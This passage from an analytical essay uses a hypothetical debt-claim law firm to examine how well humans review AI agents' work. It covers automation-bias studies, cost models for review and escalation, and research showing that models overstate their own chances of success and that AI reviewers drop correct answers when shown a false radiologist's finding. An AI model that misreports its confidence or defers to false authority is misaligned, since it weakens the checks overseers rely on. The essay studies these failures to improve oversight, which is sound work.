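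The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. These drops overstate the harm of wrong suggestions compared with working without AI, because the higher figures include the help from correct suggestions.

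In a July 2026 study, ten people who read mammograms professionally examined cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the readers had a median of 14 years' experience. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these cases when the readers used the AI.

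False alarms had the opposite effect. When the AI marked something harmless as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% without the AI. So the readers could dismiss a mark they disagreed with, but they did worse when the AI left a cancer unmarked. The size of this second effect is uncertain, because the test set included only 14 cancers that the AI had missed. It is still worrying for anyone who reviews an agent's draft, because the draft doesn't mark what the agent overlooked.

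Experience seems to protect reviewers in some studies but not in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers saw scans on which an AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the false marks but only 23% with them, while very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older mammography study by Povyakalo and colleagues that found nearly the reverse. Computer assistance raised detection by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six strongest. A firm that gives the final review to its most senior solicitor therefore can't assume that seniority will protect against the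 AI's mistakes.

Patient messages are closer to the debt-claim agent's work, because the physician reviews a draft and then sends it. In a simulation published in 2025, 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages using AI-drafted replies, four of which contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. The physicians sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). At least 13 of the 20 missed the error in each faulty draft (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). All but one sent at least one erroneous reply (Medical Economics).

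If 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix the error in each draft but only seven to nine sent the draft unedited, several must have edited it without fixing the error. A firm that counts edits as proof of careful reading would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

These experiments give the following detection rates, some of them calculated from the published counts:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs that reviewers got right |
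|---|---|---|---|
| Cited answers (Chanda and colleagues) | 46 physicians | 12.5% | 34% |
| Agent displays, third study (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 technology employees | 50% | 54% with either display |
| Patient messages (epocrates) | 20 physicians | 22% | 25–35%, depending on the draft |
| Suggested ratings (Dratsch and colleagues) | 27 radiologists | 30%, after ten correct ones | 20–46%, depending on experience |
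| Commercial mammography tool (AuntMinnie) | 10 mammogram readers | 47% | 39%, for both missed cancers and false alarms |

The tasks differ too much for an average to be useful, but every rate is below the 60% in the running example. Reviewers can catch a much larger share when mistakes are common and easy to recognise. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A garbled word in a dictated note is easier to notice than wrong advice in a fluent reply.

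### Do reviewers get worse as agents get better?

People miss rare things more often than common ones. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that missed cases rise as a disease becomes rarer. About 0.4% of people in a North American screening population have cancer, so someone reading scans may look at hundreds of healthy ones between cancers. If software removed half the scans, all of them healthy, the rate among the rest would still be only 0.8%.

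One explanation is that people become less willing to raise an alarm, even though they can still see the difference. Suppose that each document gives a reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. For correct documents the impression averages 0, for faulty ones it averages 2, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer queries any document that scores above a chosen threshold. With 1,000 documents and a 3% error rate, the results would be:

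| Threshold | Errors caught, out of 30 | Correct documents queried, out of 970 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 154 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |

At the lower threshold, six out of every seven queries are unnecessary. After weeks of this, a reviewer will probably start letting doubtful documents through, which raises the threshold and cuts detection from 84% to 50%. The reviewer is still as skilled and diligent as before, and the change spares colleagues many unnecessary queries.

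There are reasons besides rarity to expect a decline. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight requires. They trace the idea to Bainbridge (1983), who pointed out that operators of automated systems lose practice but still have to take over when something goes wrong. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. An agent that no longer invents cases can still cite a real one for the wrong point, and Chanda and colleagues' physicians were bad at spotting that kind of mistake.

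So it is plausible that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve, although none of these studies followed the same reviewers while their agent got better. It doesn't follow that more errors will reach clients. Residual error depends on both quantities, and when a reviewer makes no false corrections it is:

residual error = *p* × (1 − *d*)

In the running example, 12 of every 1,000 documents reach clients with an error. If the error rate fell to 1% and the detection rate fell to 20%, eight would. If the error rate halved to 1.5%, clients would be worse off only if the detection rate fell below 20%.

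The lower catch rate becomes dangerous when the agent gets worse again. Suppose a vendor's update returns the error rate to 3% while the solicitor still catches only 20% of errors. Now 24 of every 1,000 documents go out with errors, twice as many as at the start. The solicitor might not notice for some time, because finding six errors a month instead of two could look like bad luck.

Errors were also far more common in the experiments than in the running example, with between 12.5% and 50% of outputs wrong, compared with 3%. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases to study how high prevalence affects radiologists. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, a reviewer in an office may do worse than the participants in these studies. On the other hand, a solicitor may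 be more careful than the participants, because a solicitor who is wrong risks a career and they risked nothing.

### Review in name only

The results of all these experiments apply only if the reviewer looks at the work. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through one of the company's systems. Software identified claims that didn't match Cigna's list of accepted tests and treatments for a diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed this account of the process. The software was a fairly simple matching program, not an agent, but a firm could have professionals approve an agent's work in the same way.

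At 1.2 seconds each, a doctor could sign 3,000 denials an hour, and every decision would carry a doctor's name. The invented solicitor spends 15 minutes on a document, which is 750 times as long. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor's detection rate must be close to zero for any error that isn't obvious on the screen.

A firm can easily record how long each review takes and identify those too short for anyone to have checked the evidence. A long review is much weaker evidence that someone checked carefully. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, participants spent about four minutes on the wrong answers they accepted.

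### What improves detection

**Forming an answer first.** Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before reaching their own, so a reviewer could decide first and look at the output afterwards. Researchers have tested versions of this, with mixed results. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians always answered first, but they still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as their own earlier ones did.

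About 7% of the pathology experts' assessments went from right to wrong after inaccurate advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Such rates depend heavily on the denominator, so the 7% may not be as much better than the mammography results as it appears. Chanda and colleagues' physicians gave up 17 right answers, which is 2% of all their decisions but 35% of those in which this could have happened.

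Neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither can show how much answering first helped. In the 2026 trial that Bokov and colleagues describe, physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. For a debt claim, the solicitor could calculate the sum from the invoice and bank records before opening the draft.

**Independent second review.** Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were unrelated (1 − 0.4²). But people can share blind spots, as an agent and its critic can. If neither reviewer could find the errors in ten of the 30 faulty documents, and each caught 90% of the other 20, each would still catch 60% overall, but together they would catch only about 66%. Giving the second reviewer the client's full bank records might therefore help more than hiring a third reviewer.

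The largest test of independent review comes from breast screening. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and disputed cases go to arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used past records from 50,000 women to simulate replacing the second reader with AI. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. After arbitration, one person plus AI was no worse than two people, within a margin of 5%, at finding cancers and at clearing healthy women. The study supports using AI as one of two independent readers, but it didn't test whether two readers do better than one.

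Showing both reviewers the same AI suggestion may undermine their independence. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists examine 658 cases with and without AI. With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and agreement between the pathologists rose from 0.55 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that extra agreement must come from more pathologists being right, but some may come from pathologists making the same mistake.

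An AI reviewer can also defer to a person. Roy and colleagues gave AI agents radiology images, let them answer, and then presented a false finding. The strongest model abandoned a correct answer in one of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool, and in ten of the same 13 when it was presented as a radiologist's statement. The pilot was very small, and the two kinds of finding reached the agent in different ways, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the difference. Still, a firm that asks an AI reviewer to check a solicitor's conclusion would be wise to hide that conclusion until the reviewer has reached its own.

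**Planted errors with feedback.** Airport security software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tells screeners immediately whether they caught them. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and the software measures how often they miss the planted images. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and his colleagues found that short sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again. Comparing a claim with a set of bank statements is a different skill from spotting a knife in a picture, so the benefit may not carry over to a law firm.

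The measurement would be useful even if detection didn't improve. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an ordinary sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. If the debt-claim firm planted 50 faulty documents over several months and the solicitor caught 30, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 73%. The firm could then start to distinguish a good agent from a poor reviewer, which it could not do from the 18 corrections a month.

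Planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, or they won't measure how well the solicitor catches real mistakes. If every planted error is a wrong sum, the solicitor will get good at checking sums. The system must also withdraw each planted document after the review, whatever the solicitor decides, because otherwise the error could end up in a court filing.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate reviewers to protect their attention, train them to recognise fatigue, and add steps that slow them down at important points. The proposals are reasonable, but the paper reviews earlier research and doesn't test them on people supervising agents. Rotation could also make reviews worse, since a new reviewer knows less about the clients and how the agent usually behaves.

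The case for separating the reviewer from whoever gains by approval rests more on incentives than on experiments with AI. Cigna's doctors worked for the company that would save money from each denial. A solicitor whose bonus depends on the number of claims filed has a similar reason not to check them closely. The firm could pay for review by the hour, or give the decision to someone outside the team that profits from the volume. Neither change would help a reviewer who lacks the bank records, and an outsider may understand the case less well.

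### Does answering for the work make people check it?

The professional rules rest on the assumption that people check more carefully when they must answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) with students who performed a simulated flying task using an imperfect computer aid. Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than those who weren't held accountable.

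*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported an earlier experiment with professional pilots, in which telling them they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. Professionals may already feel so responsible that an extra instruction adds little.

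Dratsch has suggested that making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias, according to RSNA (2023), the radiologists' society that published his study. None of the experiments in the table of detection rates, including his, varied accountability. The evidence that a named person's responsibility improves the checking of AI work therefore comes mostly from cockpit simulations more than 25 years old.

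Even if the students' result applies to solicitors, signing a claim creates weaker accountability than the experiment did. The students expected to account for their performance in that session, whereas a solicitor who signs 1,000 claims a month may never have to explain one unless a client or a court complains. The firm could strengthen accountability by choosing a few approved claims each month and asking the solicitor to show which documents established the sum, the dates and the payments. It would also have to avoid judging the solicitor mainly on how many claims went out, because that would make the solicitor accountable for speed.

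## When is a review worth its cost?

Even a careful review can cost more than the errors it prevents. The debt-claim solicitor spends £25 worth of time reviewing each document, and 97% of the documents are already right. Factories faced the same problem with parts from their suppliers, and the American statistician W. Edwards Deming, known for his work with Japanese manufacturers after 1950, had a simple rule for deciding whether to inspect them.

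### Deming's all-or-none rule

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule, which comes from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. A factory can test each incoming part at a cost of *k*₁, or send it straight to the production line. If it skips the test, a share *p* of the parts will be defective, and each of those will cost *k*₂ to remove from the finished product and put right. The factory has to replace a bad part either way, so the price of the replacement cancels out. Testing saves money if the expected repair bill is larger than the cost of the test:

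*p* × *k*₂ > *k*₁, or *p* > *k*₁/*k*₂

Above that error rate, the factory should test every part. Below it, the factory should test none.

In one of Deming's examples, a television manufacturer tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing them all would save money only if more than 1% were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%, so the company was spending 30 cents per circuit to avoid an expected loss of less than half a cent. With 60 circuits in a television, that wasted nearly $18 per set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or spend $500 correcting a mistake later. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, so checking them all was worthwhile because the expected loss without a check was 50 cents per transaction.

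The rule has no middle option because it assumes a stable process in which every untested part is equally likely to be bad. Testing half the parts therefore brings half the saving or half the loss of testing them all, so either testing all of them or testing none is always at least as cheap. A factory that stops full inspection still has to test a few parts now and then to find out whether *p* has changed.

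Deming also assumes that someone tests the finished product before it leaves the factory, and that a bad part always makes it fail. The factory can therefore look up *k*₂ in its repair records. A law firm has no such test after the solicitor's review, and the first person to notice a missed error may be the debtor's lawyer or the judge. The cost of a released error, *L*, is therefore much harder to estimate than a repair bill.

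### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The factory's test finds every bad part and never damages a good one. The solicitor misses 40% of the errors, and may also introduce some. If *c* is the cost of one review, the review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L* > *c*

The first term is the loss the reviewer prevents by catching errors, and the second is the loss the reviewer causes by spoiling correct documents.

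With no false corrections, a review in the running example prevents an average loss of 0.03 × 0.6 × £2,000, or £36, and costs £25. It breaks even when the agent's error rate is £25 / (0.6 × £2,000), or about 2.1%. With a perfect reviewer, it would break even at 1.25%. So the smaller the share of errors a reviewer catches, the higher the agent's error rate must be for the review to be worth paying for.

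If the solicitor spoils 0.5% of the correct documents, that costs an average of £9.70 per document, and the gain falls to about £26. The firm is then only £1,300 a month better off than with no review, and one more spoiled document would eliminate that benefit. The table gives the monthly totals for 1,000 documents.

| Review | Residual error | Cost of reviews | Cost of released errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
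| None | 3.0% | £0 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| *d* = 60%, *f* = 0 | 1.2% | £25,000 | £24,000 | £49,000 |
| *d* = 60%, *f* = 0.5% | 1.7% | £25,000 | £33,700 | £58,700 |
| *d* = 60%, *f* = 1% | 2.2% | £25,000 | £43,400 | £68,400 |
| *d* = 40%, *f* = 0 | 1.8% | £25,000 | £36,000 | £61,000 |

In the last two rows, the review still reduces the number of errors but costs more than it saves. If the solicitor makes no false corrections, she has to catch about 42% of the errors for the review to break even, and most groups of physicians and radiologists in the experiments described earlier caught a smaller share.

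A review can do harm even when it is free. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.5% and the solicitor still spoiled 0.5% of the correct documents, the solicitor would remove three of the five errors each month and add about five new ones. Chanda and colleagues' physicians had the same problem with CORA's answers.

The formula leaves out unnecessary queries, which take time to resolve even if nobody changes the document, but these matter less than they seem to. In the earlier illustration of two reviewing thresholds, the stricter reviewer caught 25 of 30 errors and queried 154 correct documents, while the more lenient one caught 15 errors and queried 22 correct documents. If each query costs another £25 to resolve, the stricter reviewer saves the firm about £20,500 a month after all costs, and the more lenient one about £4,100. A manager who complains about needless queries may be discouraging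 the more valuable reviewer.

Deming (1975) argued in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* that most defects come from faults in the system that only management can correct, and that inspection can't add quality to finished goods. He would probably have told the firm to work on the agent first. If ten of the firm's 30 monthly errors are dates misread from poor scans, better scanning would cut the error rate to 2%, just below the break-even rate. The firm could then stop reviewing and lose £40,000 a month, compared with £49,000 for reviewing the unimproved agent's work.

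But under that plan the firm would send out 20 faulty documents a month instead of 12. If it improved the scans and kept the review, the total would be £41,000, with eight faulty documents. Near the break-even rate, the two choices cost almost the same but differ a lot in how many clients receive a faulty document, so a firm that is unsure of its figures near that rate has good reason to keep reviewing.

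### Does delegating save any time?

Deming's rule helps a firm decide whether to review work it has already delegated. If review is compulsory, the firm must instead decide whether delegating is quicker than having a professional do the work from the start.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a study by OpenAI, give a formula for this. They had AI models carry out tasks based on real work in 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Experts in each occupation then compared the results with a human professional's work without being told which was which. For an expert who tries the model once, reviews the output, and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't good enough, the expected time is

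*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Delegation saves time only if *w*, the share of outputs that the expert accepts, exceeds (*M* + *R*)/*H*, where *M* is the agent's time, *R* is the review time, and *H* is the time the expert would take alone. The agent's time is usually negligible, so the threshold is roughly *R*/*H*. On the 220 tasks in the analysis, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version, so the threshold was about 27%.

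The table shows how many times faster the work was with the model than when an expert did it alone. A figure below 1 means using the model was slower.

| Model | Share of outputs accepted | No review | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

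GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as an expert, but reviewing its work and redoing the failures reduced the saving to only about 11% of the expert's time. The last column assumes that the expert keeps asking until an output is acceptable, which takes (*M* + *R*)/*w* on average. The threshold for saving time is the same, so retrying saves more time with a good model and wastes more with a poor one. The formula also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but better instructions might improve the second attempt, and an agent that failed because of a bad scan may fail again.

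These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the shares are out of date. The standard for acceptance was also strict, because Patwardhan and colleagues counted an output only when the grader preferred it to the human's work. A solicitor would normally send out an adequate letter even if a colleague could have written a better one. When other experts looked at GPT-5's losing outputs, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If an expert had accepted all of GPT-5's other outputs, *w* would have been above 80%, and the average time would have fallen from nearly seven hours to about three.

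The formula assumes a perfect reviewer. A careless expert appears to save more time, because accepting a bad output is quicker than redoing it. At GPT-5's original acceptance rate, an expert who noticed only 60% of the inferior outputs would take an average of 261 minutes instead of 360, and would let inferior work through on 24% of tasks. A firm that measured only the hours saved would prefer this expert to the careful one. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs to be catastrophic.

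The formula also assumes that nobody would review a human's work, which biases it against the agent. If a supervisor would spend the same 109 minutes reviewing a trainee's version, the threshold falls from 27% to about 21%.

Delegation is an easy decision for the debt-claim firm. If a solicitor would take an hour to draft a claim by hand (an invented figure), using the agent with full review takes about 17 minutes of the solicitor's time. Delegation is much less promising for tasks that take almost as long to check as to do. If checking a draft took 50 minutes, the solicitor would have to accept more than 83% of the drafts for delegation to save any time.

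### When output outruns review

The formulas treat each document separately, but reviewers have limited hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened at a mid-sized software company after its chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it into the product.

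The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, when the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Total pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by moving review to software.

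| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the starting shares come from the same period as the starting volume, the number of changes with no human review grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar ones by the same developers.

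Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the dropped reviews had cost more than they were worth, as Deming's rule would predict for low-risk changes. But these measures capture only problems that someone noticed and fixed, and He et al. warn that they miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. A software company can also undo a bad change far more easily than a solicitor can withdraw a claim.

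The company was an unusually favourable place to try this because it didn't limit spending on AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. The results therefore can't show how review would change at a typical firm.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a different consequence of faster drafting: developers' coding activity rose much more than the number of releases they published. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (versions meant for people to use). In four large app marketplaces, the number of new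 apps rose moderately, but their total use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are needed in fixed proportions, such as one reader for each document, while an elasticity above one would mean that enough AI output could make up for almost any shortage of people.

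A simplified version of their model shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Let *A* be the amount of AI-drafted work and *E* the amount of human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important. Finished output is then

*Y* = (0.5 × *A*⁻³ + 0.5 × *E*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the drafts while human effort stays the same raises finished output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for this illustration. The study doesn't separate review from the other human steps, and its estimates leave out software that companies build for internal use. Still, the calculation shows why a much faster agent may add little to the output of a firm whose solicitor is already fully booked.

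The two studies suggest that when drafts arrive faster than people can read them, work either waits for review or goes out with less of it. The debt-claim solicitor has time for only about 700 of the 1,000 documents, so the firm could hold back the rest or shorten each review to ten minutes. If the shorter review caught 45% of errors (another invented figure), the total monthly cost would be about £49,700, slightly more than the £49,000 for the full review. But about 16 or 17 faulty documents would go out instead of 12. The firm could make this comparison only if it had measured the share of errors caught at both speeds.

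A shortage of time also makes each review cost more than the solicitor's pay for that time. The £25 figure is based on £100 an hour. If the solicitor has to turn away work worth £160 an hour, each review costs £40, which is more than its £36 gain. A busy firm will therefore be under pressure to drop reviews even if the agent is no better than before. He et al. recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a person. A firm that does this at least decides to review less, instead of doing so because everyone is behind.

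### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs a value for *p* that will still be right next month. Deming held that a manufacturer cannot rationally predict its product and costs unless the process is in "statistical control", meaning that it varies only at random around a steady level. He considered this an achievement, since factories don't reach it naturally. An agent may have even more trouble staying in statistical control, because vendors update it and the kinds of cases that clients send change.

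The answer can change when the agent's error rate varies over time. Suppose the agent makes errors in 1% of documents for eight months of the year and in 5% for the other four, after bad updates. The average is 2.3%, above the break-even rate of 2.1%. If the firm can't tell the good months from the bad ones, reviewing everything costs about £524,000 a year and reviewing nothing costs £560,000. If it could tell them apart, reviewing only in the bad months would cost £420,000. Knowing the current error rate would therefore save about £104,000 a year, so the firm could spend up to that much on estimating the rate.

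Papadakis analysed several manufacturing cases in which companies followed Deming's rule and saved money by inspecting everything. Deming wanted companies to improve their processes until they no longer needed to do this, but in several cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

The value of *L* can be just as misleading. If one released error in 200 costs £200,000 and the others cost £2,000, the true average is almost £3,000, and the break-even error rate falls from 2.1% to 1.4%. With 12 released errors a month, the firm would see a £200,000 error about once every 17 months, so a full year's records might contain none. Some losses never appear in the records. Deming thought that nobody could put a dollar value on an unhappy customer or on the resulting loss of business. He suspected that Japanese manufacturers would have rejected statistical quality control in 1949 if they had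 relied on cost-benefit analysis.

Who bears the loss also matters. If the firm pays £500 of each £2,000 and the client absorbs the rest, a review saves the firm only £9. A firm that looked only at its own accounts would stop reviewing unless the error rate passed 8%. An error can also harm someone who isn't a client, such as a person the firm sues for a debt they never owed. The calculation should include all these losses.

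Finally, some duties to check apply whatever the cost. Under California's guidance, for example, a lawyer must approve every court document, however reliable the agent is. The firm can still work out the net cost of complying by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. If the agent's error rate fell to 1%, a £25 review would prevent an average loss of £12, so the firm would have to recover the other £13 in its fee or decide whether the work was still worth taking.

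## Which outputs should be sent to a person?

The break-even error rate of 2.1% is based on the assumption that every document from the debt-claim agent is equally likely to be wrong. But a claim based on one clear invoice from a regular client is probably safer than one based on a blurred scan and 40 emails. If the firm could tell such documents apart, it could review only those whose chance of error exceeds the break-even rate. Engineers call this escalation, which means passing a case to a person because the case is uncertain, unusual or high-stakes.

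Suppose software gives each of the month's 1,000 documents a risk score and flags the 200 highest, which contain 24 of the 30 errors. Then 12% of the flagged documents are wrong, compared with 0.75% of the other 800.

| | Review everything | Review only the flagged 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 250 hours | 50 hours |
| Errors caught | 18 | About 14 |
| Faulty documents released | 12 | About 16 |
| Cost of reviews | £25,000 | £5,000 |
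| Cost of released errors | £24,000 | £31,200 |
| Total | £49,000 | £36,200 |

Selective review saves almost £13,000 a month, but about four more faulty documents go out. Reading the other 800 documents would cost £20,000 and prevent only £7,200 of losses. The solicitor still answers for the six errors in those 800 and for the ten or so missed in the flagged documents.

The firm could use some of the saved time to read the flagged documents more slowly. If the solicitor caught 75% of the errors in them, selective review would catch 18 errors, the same as reading everything. That may be achievable, because errors are four times as common in the flagged pile and people tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. Under California's guidance, the firm would have to read every court claim, but it could use the scores to decide which to read more slowly.

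### Chow's reject option

The idea is much older than AI agents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to answer, such as one that reads handwritten digits. The system should pass a case to someone else when the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a refusal. Engineers call this the reject option.

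For the debt-claim firm, it amounts to applying Deming's comparison to one document at a time. A person should review document *i* when

*p*ᵢ × *d* × *L*ᵢ > *c*

where *p*ᵢ is that document's chance of error and *L*ᵢ is the loss if the error gets out. For a claim that would cost £20,000 to put right, the break-even rate falls to about 0.2%. For a reminder that would cost £200, it rises to about 21%. A single cut-off for every document would therefore send the solicitor too many reminders and too few large claims.

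Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases refused at each threshold. If a slightly stricter threshold sends 100 more documents to a person, each with a 2% chance of error, the released documents should contain two fewer errors. The firm could therefore estimate how many errors it is releasing by adding up the scores of the released documents, without opening any of them. In the example, the 800 scores should add up to six.

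This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, though in real problems they usually aren't. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and found that this helped classify remote-sensing images. The firm could set separate cut-offs for reminders, letters and claims, based on its record with each.

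### Does a model's confidence reveal its errors?

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the model how confident it is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the right answer at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. High confidence in each step doesn't justify high confidence in the whole task, because small risks add up over a long task.

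In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 difficult software tasks. For each model, separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Some gave their estimate before the attempt, when they could read the existing code but not run or change it. Others gave theirs after seeing the finished work, and some of these were told to look for bugs first.

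The last three columns of the table give the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.50, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | Ranking, before | Ranking, after | Ranking, after a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
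| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, but overconfidence is easier to fix than poor ranking. A firm that kept records could learn that an estimate of 73% means a 35% chance of success. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this kind of correction cut the average gap between estimated and actual success from 42 percentage points to one. But the ranking stayed as poor as before, because the correction changes the estimates without changing their order. In the running example, an agent that gave every debt claim a 97% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help anyone choose which claims to read.

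For all three models, estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after seeing the finished work, although the differences were too small to be statistically significant. On one task involving a new dark-mode setting for a web browser, an agent that hadn't seen any solution gave a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. Another agent gave an 82% chance after seeing a plausible solution, which then failed.

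Selective review misses confident errors like this one. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. A firm that reviewed only work rated below 70% would have released those failures unread. Watching for a loss of confidence during the task wouldn't have helped much either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell at least as far on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed.

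The bug hunt cut the share of failed tasks that received high estimates of success from 72% to 45%. One of the failed tasks was a one-line fix. A standard reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, but the bug hunter gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would drop the new information. A bug hunt cost $0.52 per task, against $0.23 for an ordinary check, and either is trivial next to a £25 review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad work, so the bug hunt made the model less confident without helping it tell the two apart.

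These were hard tasks, the sample was small, and newer models have replaced all three, so a debt-claim agent's scores might be better. But if they ranked documents only as well as the best result in the table, 0.64, and the scores of correct and faulty documents followed bell curves of equal width, the top 200 documents would contain about 11 of the 30 errors instead of 24. The other 800 would have an error rate of about 2.4%, which is above the break-even rate, so the firm should review those too. Reviewing only the flagged documents would cost about £52,000 a month in total, more than the £49,000 for reviewing everything.

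### Other warning signs

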